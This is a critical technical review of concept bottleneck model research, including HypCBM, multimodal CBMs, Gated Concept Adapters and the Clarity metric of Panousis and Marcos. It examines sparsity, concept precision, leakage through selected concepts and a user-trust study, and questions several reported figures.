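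The paper doesn't say whether the researchers retrained the final layer after the cut. If they didn't, some of the drop in accuracy comes from using weights that were fitted to the removed activations. If they did, the drop reflects information missing from the remaining activations.

Even with retraining, the test would be weak evidence about sparsity learned during training, because the baseline ranks concepts by activation instead of learning which to keep. Some phrases may have higher CLIP similarities than others for almost any image. If "outdoor scene" always scores between 0.24 and 0.27 and "red head" never exceeds 0.23, ranking by raw similarity will put "outdoor scene" first even for a woodpecker. UCBM's selectors learn an offset for each concept to correct for such differences, and HypCBM divides each angle by the width of the cone. The matched test does show that having few active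 concepts is not enough to produce HypCBM's accuracy, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from choosing them well.

### How much the cones add

The cut baseline and HypCBM also have different backbones. A linear classifier is 3.2 points more accurate on CIFAR-100 and 1.1 points more accurate on SUN397 with HyCoCLIP's features than with CLIP-20M's, so the backbone may account for some of HypCBM's lead.

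Comparing the two models on HyCoCLIP removes that difference. Without a budget limit, HypCBM is 2.7 points more accurate on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 points more accurate on both SUN397 and ImageNet. Sparse activations from cones are therefore at least as accurate as dense ones from cosine similarity. At a budget of 5, HypCBM's lead is 18.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 15.0 on SUN397, but the comparison may favour HypCBM because cosine similarity ignores the distances from the centre that HyCoCLIP uses to separate general from specific concepts.

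The baseline is also unusually weak at low budgets. With OpenAI's CLIP, it reaches 28.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 17.4 on ImageNet at a budget of 5. Srivastava and colleagues reported 56.5 and 52.9 for the label-free model at the same NEC, using CLIP's ResNet-50. The baseline is probably lower because the HypCBM paper takes activations directly from the similarities, while Oikarinen and colleagues learn a projection. HypCBM reaches 44.3 and 17.9 per cent, which is also below the figures from Srivastava and colleagues, though its backbone was trained on a twentieth of the data.

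The researchers come closest to removing the sparsity when they apply cones to other backbones. CLIP's vectors all have the same length, so every cone has the same very small width. To get usable results from CLIP and from MERU, an earlier hyperbolic model, they roughly doubled η, which made most concepts active. On SUN397 with no budget, accuracy was 67.3 per cent with CLIP, 69.7 with MERU and 72.3 with HyCoCLIP. At a budget of 50, CLIP and MERU fell to about 51 per cent, while HyCoCLIP fell only to 69.9. This fits the idea that well-chosen zeros help most when the weights are sparse, but the backbone changed along with the number of active concepts. Raising η on HyCoCLIP alone would be a cleaner test.

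Fewer active concepts also make HypCBM's explanations less coherent. If "school" is active, its parent concept "building" should be too. On SUN397, the share of active child concepts whose parent was also active fell from 84 per cent at an η of 1.5 to 54 at 1.4 and 17 at 1.2. Cosine similarity on the same backbone gave lower shares of 44, 26 and 5 per cent. At the η of 1.4 that the paper uses for SUN397, almost half of the active child concepts lacked an active parent, although the paper describes the activations as hierarchically consistent by construction.

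### A small norm is not a count of zeros

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace the weight matrix with a second concept layer. One layer scores the image on each concept and the other scores the class name on the same concepts, so a user can add a class by typing its name. The score of class k is

$$s_k = e^{\tau}\,\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{top } n} c_j\, t_{kj}}{\lVert c \rVert_2\, \lVert t_k \rVert_2}$$

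where c_j is the image's activation for concept j, t_kj is the class name's activation for it, and τ is a learned temperature. A ReLU first sets negative activations to zero on both sides. The sum then includes only the n largest products, usually five. These can be different concepts for every image, so the limit is looser than an NEC of 5, which fixes the weights for each class.

Shi and colleagues tested the ReLU by comparing it with a sigmoid (which maps every value to between 0 and 1), with squaring, and with no activation function. They scaled the activations to unit length and measured the L1 norm.

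| Function | L1 norm, images | L1 norm, text | Mean highest class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 60.7 | 0.002 |
| Squaring | 58.8 | 23.5 | 0.044 |
| Sigmoid | 11.7 | 11.7 | 0.079 |
| ReLU | 2.7 | 5.7 | 0.271 |

The ReLU gives a norm at least four times smaller for images and two times smaller for text. Shi and colleagues write that the extra sparsity doesn't reduce accuracy, but they give no accuracy for any of the four versions. They take the higher score as a sign of confidence, but the score rises whenever the image and text activations concentrate on the same few concepts, regardless of which class is correct. Five products sum to 1 if both put equal activation on the same five concepts and none elsewhere, compared with 0.001 if both spread evenly over the 4,751 concepts of the ImageNet model.

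Even when the activation vector has unit length, its L1 norm doesn't measure how many activations are zero. Four activations of 0.5 have unit length and an L1 norm of 2. One activation of 0.995 and a hundred of 0.01 have almost the same length and norm, but 101 activations are non-zero instead of four. In the table, the sigmoid's L1 norm for images is a fifth of the norm with squaring, but every concept is still active because a sigmoid never outputs zero.

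The L1 norm does set a lower limit on the number of active concepts. A unit-length vector with m non-zero entries has an L1 norm of at most √m, so a norm of 2.7 for images means at least 8 active concepts on average, and a norm of 5.7 for class names means at least 33. The true numbers could be far higher. Shi and colleagues estimate that about ten concepts typically contribute to a match between an image and a class before the model picks the top five.

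### More active concepts, similar accuracy

Another experiment in the same paper provides better evidence because it changes how many concepts are active and reports accuracy. As in VLG-CBM, an object detector checks only for the concepts listed for an image's class, and the main model treats all others as absent. Shi and colleagues trained a second version that leaves the unlisted concepts out of the concept loss, with the same 4,751 concepts and the same settings.

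In the second version, an average of 106 more of these unchecked concepts per image had an activation above 0.5, but accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same, at 81.4 per cent compared with 81.9 for the main model. Each class score still used only a few products. The sparser activations were not necessarily more truthful, because in a small audit people judged 72.9 per cent of the sampled high-activation concepts outside the detector's list to be present in the image.

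When Shi and colleagues set the unchecked concepts to zero at test time, the main model's accuracy rose to 86.5 per cent. Deciding which concepts to remove requires knowing the image's true class, so this gain isn't evidence that sparsity helps. In a separate test they also removed the listed concepts that the detector had not found, and accuracy fell from 81.7 to 50.7 per cent. Which concepts are set to zero matters more here than how many.

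A model trained to use five concepts also loses less accuracy than the CIFAR-100 baseline did when concepts are removed after training. Shi and colleagues kept only the concepts that contributed most to each prediction. With five, three and one concepts, accuracy was 81.7, 79.2 and 47.4 per cent on ImageNet, and 76.5, 72.6 and 40.4 per cent on CUB. This method ranks concepts by their contribution to the match, while the HypCBM test used activation alone. It probably also favours the original prediction, because it can remove evidence for rival classes.

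### Size and spread in a text model

*Gated Concept Adapters* separately tests its penalty on the size of activations and its entropy penalty on their spread. A third penalty pushes the gates towards zero, but these are soft gates with values between 0 and 1, so they never close completely. The paper therefore measures concentration instead of counting zeros.

The main test uses GoEmotions, a set of short comments labelled with 28 categories of emotion. The model has 672 unnamed concepts, 56 at each of 12 layers. The researchers removed each penalty in turn and averaged the results over five training runs. Macro-F1 scores each label by combining how often the model is right when it assigns the label with the share of true cases it finds, then averages these scores. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all concepts have equal activation and close to 1 if a few have nearly all of it.

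| Training | Macro-F1 | Activation in the ten largest concepts | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concept penalties | 45.0% | 6.8% | 0.55 |
| All selected penalties | 45.3% | 13.0% | 0.74 |
| Without the size penalty | 45.5% | 7.6% | 0.60 |
| Without the entropy penalty | 46.2% | 12.0% | 0.71 |
| Without the gate penalty | 45.5% | 12.7% | 0.73 |

Removing the size penalty undoes most of the concentration, while removing the entropy penalty barely changes it. This is surprising, since only the entropy penalty directly rewards concentration. The size penalty seems to shrink weak activations more than strong ones. The result applies to the penalty strengths the researchers chose, and a stronger entropy penalty might have had a larger effect.

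Macro-F1 is highest without the entropy penalty, but the gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 1.2 points. The researchers also scaled all the penalties together, including those against redundant and incoherent concepts. As they raised these from zero to 1.5 times the selected strength, the share of activation in the ten most strongly activated concepts rose from 6.9 to 16.6 per cent, while macro-F1 stayed between 45.1 and 45.4.

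The ordinary network, RoBERTa, scored 52.3 per cent in the main experiments, against 45.9 for the concept model. A version with the same kind of bottleneck but no concept penalties scored 45.1. Most of the loss therefore comes from sending the prediction through the concept layers, and concentrating the activations adds no measurable loss.

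## Whether the selected concepts are true of the image: the Clarity study

A model can switch off most of its concepts while losing little accuracy, but the concepts it keeps may still not be true of the image. Panousis and Marcos checked this on CUB and SUN, two datasets in which people have labelled each photograph with the attributes it shows. Two of their models classify birds almost equally well and keep similarly few concepts, but 54 per cent of the active concepts are true of the photograph in one model and only 18 per cent in the other. The main difference is that the first model learned its concepts from human labels.

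### Three quantities in one score

Clarity is the harmonic mean of three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{S} + \dfrac{1}{P} + \dfrac{1}{A}}$$

S is the share of concepts that are inactive for an image (1 minus the retained share), P is concept precision and A is classification accuracy. The best model for CUB has an S of 0.966, a P of 0.538 and an A of 0.775. The reciprocals of these values are 1.035, 1.859 and 1.290, which add up to 4.184, so Clarity is 3 / 4.184 = 0.717. The ordinary average of S, P and A would be 0.760.

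Clarity is a harmonic mean, so one low term keeps the whole score low. About a tenth of CUB's 312 attributes are present in a typical photograph, so concepts picked at random have a precision of about 0.10. At that precision Clarity can't exceed 0.25, even if the model is perfectly accurate and almost all its concepts are inactive. Panousis and Marcos want the metric to be this strict because they regard a model with wrong concepts as a black box, however sparse and accurate it is.

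Many earlier studies instead measured binary accuracy, the share of all concepts, present or absent, that a model gets right. A model that marks every attribute as absent would score about 90 per cent on CUB. Two models in the Clarity study have binary accuracies of 88.2 and 89.1 per cent but precisions of 0.181 and 0.444.

Clarity doesn't penalise a model for leaving out concepts that are present, because a good short explanation doesn't have to be complete. For a photograph of a Cactus Wren with 34 labelled attributes, the model with the highest Clarity selected 12 concepts, of which 6 were correct. The most accurate model selected 27, of which 2 were correct.

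Clarity also increases little with a shorter list once most concepts are inactive. If the best model used 21 concepts per photograph instead of 11, with the same precision and accuracy, a reader would have nearly twice as many concepts to check, but the model's Clarity would fall only from 0.717 to 0.710.

### Three gates on two kinds of concept score

The CUB experiments use 5,990 photographs for training and 5,790 for testing. SUN has 14,340 photographs and 102 attributes, a few of which, such as "stressful", are not strictly visible.

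The concept scores come from either CLIP's similarities or an attribute predictor. CLIP's similarities compare the photograph with the attribute's name and need no concept labels. The predictor is a linear layer on CLIP's image embedding, trained on the human labels for each photograph. It is far better at telling photographs with an attribute from those without it. On CUB with ViT-B/16, the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, is 0.88 for the predictor and 0.54 for CLIP's similarities. On SUN the figures are 0.95 and 0.75.

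Panousis and Marcos put three kinds of gate on these scores. All three compute a value for each concept from the image embedding and multiply the concept's score by it:

- The L1 gate uses a sigmoid, and training penalises the sum of the gate values. Unlike the usual L1 penalty in a CBM, this one acts on activations, not weights.
- The L0 gate stretches the sigmoid's output to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cuts it off at 0 and 1. An output of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then exactly 0. The penalty approximates the number of open gates.
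- The Bernoulli gate is the random mask of the Concept Discovery Model.

After training, they freeze the gates and count a concept as active if its gate value exceeds a threshold. They try 17 thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.9, retrain the final layer for each one, and report the result with the highest Clarity. They don't describe a separate validation set for CUB, so they may have chosen the threshold on the test photographs, which would make the results somewhat optimistic. Choosing a threshold this way also requires attribute labels.

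The table gives the results on CUB with ViT-L/14.

| Source of scores | Gate | Accuracy | Retained share | Active concepts | Concept precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | L1 | 68.8% | 2.6% | 8 | 0.175 | 0.37 |
| CLIP similarity | L0 | 83.2% | 16.3% | 51 | 0.153 | 0.33 |
| CLIP similarity | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 4.4% | 14 | 0.183 | 0.38 |
| Attribute predictor | L1 | 77.3% | 5.9% | 18 | 0.474 | 0.67 |
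| Attribute predictor | L0 | 80.0% | 15.7% | 49 | 0.339 | 0.56 |
| Attribute predictor | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 3.4% | 11 | 0.538 | 0.72 |

The Bernoulli gate has the highest Clarity here, but the L1 gate beats it on SUN with CLIP scores. Panousis and Marcos don't claim that one gate is best, and they call their results indicative because they couldn't try every setting.

### Labels matter more than the number of zeros

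The two L0 rows are the most closely matched comparison because they use the same backbone and gate type and keep almost the same number of concepts. Learning from human labels more than doubles precision, from 0.153 to 0.339, while accuracy falls by about 3 points. With the Bernoulli gate, learning from labels almost triples precision, and accuracy rises by about 1 point.

Changing the number of active concepts has a much smaller effect when the scores come from CLIP. With ViT-B/16, the L1 gate on CLIP scores keeps about 6 concepts per bird and has a precision of 0.181, while the L0 gate on the attribute predictor keeps about 56 and has a precision of 0.331. Across both datasets and both backbones, every model with an attribute predictor is more precise than every model with CLIP scores.

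Sparsity does raise precision when the concept scores are good. Panousis and Marcos also trained a standard CBM, with the attribute predictor, a dense final layer and no gate, and set every concept score below a threshold to zero. With 96 per cent of the concepts retained, precision was 0.106, about the level of chance, and accuracy was 81.1 per cent. With 6.4 per cent retained, precision rose to 0.653 and accuracy fell to 61.7 per cent. With 0.8 per cent retained, precision was 0.878 and accuracy 15.4 per cent. Concepts with low scores therefore account for much of this model's accuracy, either because their absence from the image is useful evidence or because their scores leak information about the species.

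*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of concept supervision, supports the same conclusion. It compares several models on the same list of 112 CUB concepts, using concept F1, which penalises both false and missed concepts. The label-free model scored 0.48 and VLG-CBM scored 0.79. Both use the same solver to make their weights sparse, but the label-free model learns its concepts from CLIP, while VLG-CBM learns them from an object detector. A CBM trained on human labels for every image scored 0.86.

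A model may not need labels for every image to predict concepts well. Debole and colleagues also built a hybrid model, VH-CBM, with human labels for only 340 of about 4,800 training images. It uses a Gaussian process to extend these labels to other images, predicting similar concepts for images with similar embeddings. Its concept F1 was 0.82 with CLIP's features and 0.89 with those of DINOv3, a network trained on images without labels. Its final layer is trained without a sparsity penalty, so these concept scores are not a result of sparse weights.

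The bird labels may make this task easier than it looks. If Debole and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' cleaned labels, which are the same for every bird of a species, a model could predict the concepts correctly by recognising the species, without detecting the attributes. Panousis and Marcos avoid this problem by using the labels of individual photographs.

The label-free model's low concept F1 barely affects its accuracy. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, its F1 for predicting bird species was 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the CBM trained on human labels. The same paper attributes the poor concepts to the source of the labels. On CUB, CLIP's concept annotations had an average precision of 53 per cent and Grounding DINO's had 97 per cent. On a dataset of computer-generated coloured shapes, however, Grounding DINO's precision was only 18 per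 cent and CLIP's was 32 per cent.

### Keeping the highest scores instead

A learned gate might be useful because it finds the concepts that are in the photograph. Panousis and Marcos tested this on CUB by comparing a learned gate with a rule that keeps the K highest concept scores and involves no learning, with the same backbone, ViT-L/14.

| Concepts kept | CLIP similarity, accuracy | CLIP similarity, precision | Attribute predictor, accuracy | Attribute predictor, precision |
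|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 21.7% | 0.216 | 22.6% | 0.803 |
| Top 8 | 28.2% | 0.212 | 34.1% | 0.754 |
| Top 16 | 34.2% | 0.192 | 47.8% | 0.676 |
| Top 32 | 43.2% | 0.171 | 60.7% | 0.547 |
| Top 64 | 50.6% | 0.141 | 70.8% | 0.383 |
| Bernoulli gate (14 and 11 concepts) | 76.4% | 0.183 | 77.5% | 0.538 |

With CLIP scores, the gate gives 33 points higher accuracy than using the top 32 concepts, but only 0.012 higher precision. The top 16 concepts are closer in number to the gate's selection and slightly more precise, yet the gate is 42 points more accurate. So the gate makes the model much better at recognising birds without choosing concepts that are more often true of them.

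With the attribute predictor, the gate even lowers precision. It keeps about 11 concepts, of which 54 per cent are correct, compared with 75 per cent of the top 8 and 68 per cent of the top 16. The gate doesn't depend on the predictor's score, so it can keep a concept with a low score. However, accuracy is 30 points higher with the gate than with the top 16.

As with the Concept Discovery Model, the choice of concepts may itself carry information about the class. This is an inference that Panousis and Marcos didn't test, but other research has shown similar leakage when one model selects parts of the input and a second model predicts from them. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the selection can encode the prediction when the two models are trained together. According to *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), accuracy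 can then be unrealistically high whether or not the selected features are relevant.

Another, more benign explanation is that many of the highest scores may belong to attributes that most birds share, such as black eyes, while the gate can select attributes that distinguish one species from another. This could explain much of the gain with the attribute predictor, but it is less convincing for CLIP scores, because more than 80 per cent of the concepts the gate selects are not in the photograph.

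One could separate the two explanations by training the final layer on random selections of concepts and then giving it the gate's selections. The final layer could not have learned a code from the gate, so any gain over using the highest scores would have to come from the concepts themselves. This is close to the remedy of Jethani and colleagues, whose predictor learns to work with any subset of the input. Panousis and Marcos instead retrain the final layer on the frozen gate's selections, which lets it learn whatever code the gate uses.

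### Models with sparse weights

Panousis and Marcos also tested the post-hoc CBM, the label-free CBM and Sparse-CBM, three earlier models that they describe as sparse across the whole dataset. They group all three with methods that typically set some of the final layer's weights to zero, although Semenov and colleagues designed Sparse-CBM to concentrate its activations. Each model used the 312 CUB attributes as its concept list and ViT-L/14 as its backbone.

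Fixed weights don't say which concepts are active for a particular photograph, so the appendix defines this separately. A concept j counts as active for image x if

$$\left| W_{yj}\, c_j(x) \right| > \tau$$

where y is the class that the model predicts and τ is a threshold. In other words, the concept's contribution to the predicted class has to be large enough, whatever its sign.

| Model | Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Retained share | Concept precision | Clarity |
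|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | CLIP | 55.5% | 16.8% | 0.109 | 0.246 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 74.1% | 9.8% | 0.0006 | 0.002 |
| Sparse-CBM | CLIP | 34.2% | 16.2% | 0.100 | 0.213 |
| Bernoulli gate | CLIP | 76.4% | 4.4% | 0.183 | 0.383 |
| Bernoulli gate | Attribute predictor | 77.5% | 3.4% | 0.538 | 0.717 |
| Standard CBM, threshold of 0.5 | Attribute predictor | 61.7% | 6.4% | 0.653 | 0.711 |

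The table uses the three-part formula for the standard CBM's Clarity. Panousis and Marcos report 0.635, which is the harmonic mean of precision and accuracy alone. Leaving out the sparsity term for this model makes the Bernoulli gate's lead look like 0.08, when it is less than 0.01. A plain CBM with good labels and a fixed threshold is therefore about as good as the learned gate by this measure. Its concepts are more often true of the image, though the gated model classifies more birds correctly.

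The label-free model's precision of 0.0006 is hard to believe. With about 30 active concepts per photograph, that precision would mean one correct concept for every 55 photographs, while choosing concepts at random would give about three per photograph. Poor concept scores should bring precision down to chance, not far below it. Debole and colleagues found that the label-free model's concept scores on CUB were close to guessing, which would suggest a precision nearer 0.10. An error in the evaluation seems the most likely cause, so the figure shouldn't count as evidence against sparse weights.

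The definition of an active concept also puts these models at a disadvantage. The label-free model often uses the absence of a concept as evidence. That concept counts as active although the annotators correctly marked it as absent, so the model loses precision even though absence can be valid evidence.

However, the definition makes the weight-sparse models look sparser than the gated ones, because it counts only contributions to the predicted class. In the earlier example with six concepts and three classes, the version with sparse weights would have two active concepts by this definition, although all six affect the prediction.

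Panousis and Marcos argue from this comparison that sparsity across a whole population of images works poorly for individual images. Training chooses the weights that best separate the classes on average, without requiring a concept to be present in the image being explained. They argue that gates can adapt to each image.

The first part of the argument is sound, because a rule such as "red head counts towards woodpecker" doesn't determine whether a particular bird's head is red. The model depends on its concept scores for that. But gates don't solve this problem, since their training doesn't require the concept to be present either. With CLIP scores, the Bernoulli gate is somewhat more precise than the post-hoc CBM, at 0.183 compared with 0.109, but keeping only the top 32 similarities gives 0.171. The most precise model in the table is the standard CBM, which has no gate that adapts to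 the image.

A fair comparison of the two levels of sparsity would need a model with sparse weights and a model with a gate, both using the attribute predictor's scores. The study doesn't include the first. All its models with sparse weights get their concepts from CLIP, whereas its best gated model learns them from human labels.

The short concept list is another limitation. Instead of its usual generated list, the label-free model has to use 312 attributes that people chose for annotating birds. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* reports that such restricted lists can lower the accuracy of models designed for longer ones. Panousis and Marcos used this list because they can measure precision only for concepts that people have labelled, and they name this dependence on labels as the main limitation of Clarity. For lists of thousands of concepts, they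 suggest indirect checks, such as editing a feature out of an image and seeing whether its concept score falls.

### Whether people trust the explanations

Panousis and Marcos also tested whether people trust a model more when its Clarity is high. They recruited 50 participants online, who needed no knowledge of birds. Each participant saw 30 CUB photographs with a model's active concepts (up to 70) and the contribution of each concept. Contributions that supported the prediction were green, and those that opposed it were red. Participants then judged whether the model had classified the bird correctly, on a five-point scale from "almost sure it's wrong" to "almost sure it's right". Each model's trust score was the average of these answers, converted to numbers from −2 to 2.

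Trust scores averaged 0.79 for models with an attribute predictor and −0.03 for models with CLIP scores. Across models, trust had a correlation of 0.975 with Clarity, 0.940 with precision, 0.632 with sparsity and −0.468 with accuracy. The correlations with sparsity and accuracy could easily be due to chance.

These correlations seem to rest on only eight models. The researchers obtained 800 combinations of photograph and explanation from 100 photographs, which implies eight models, and the published p-values also fit that number. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation with precision runs from about 0.70 to 0.99, so the study can't show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does. The correlation for Clarity is 0.975 with or without sparsity in the measure.

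The eight models also form two groups, with little variation in Clarity inside each. Models with an attribute predictor average 0.56, and models with CLIP scores average 0.25. Almost any quantity that differs clearly between the groups would therefore correlate strongly with trust. The result is good evidence that people trust explanations more when the concepts come from human labels, but weak evidence for this particular formula.

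The trust score also doesn't measure whether participants judged predictions correctly. A participant who is almost sure that a prediction is right adds 2 to the model's score, whether or not it is right. Panousis and Marcos conclude that people can't reliably judge models with low Clarity, but they report only average trust and not how often participants were correct. The answers for the CLIP models had a standard deviation of 1.38, almost as much as if people had used all five options equally often, so many participants must have had a definite opinion even though the average was near zero. If they mostly said "right" for correct predictions and "wrong" for mistakes, the explanations would have been useful despite the low average. Comparing each of the 1,500 answers with the model's actual result could show whether they did.
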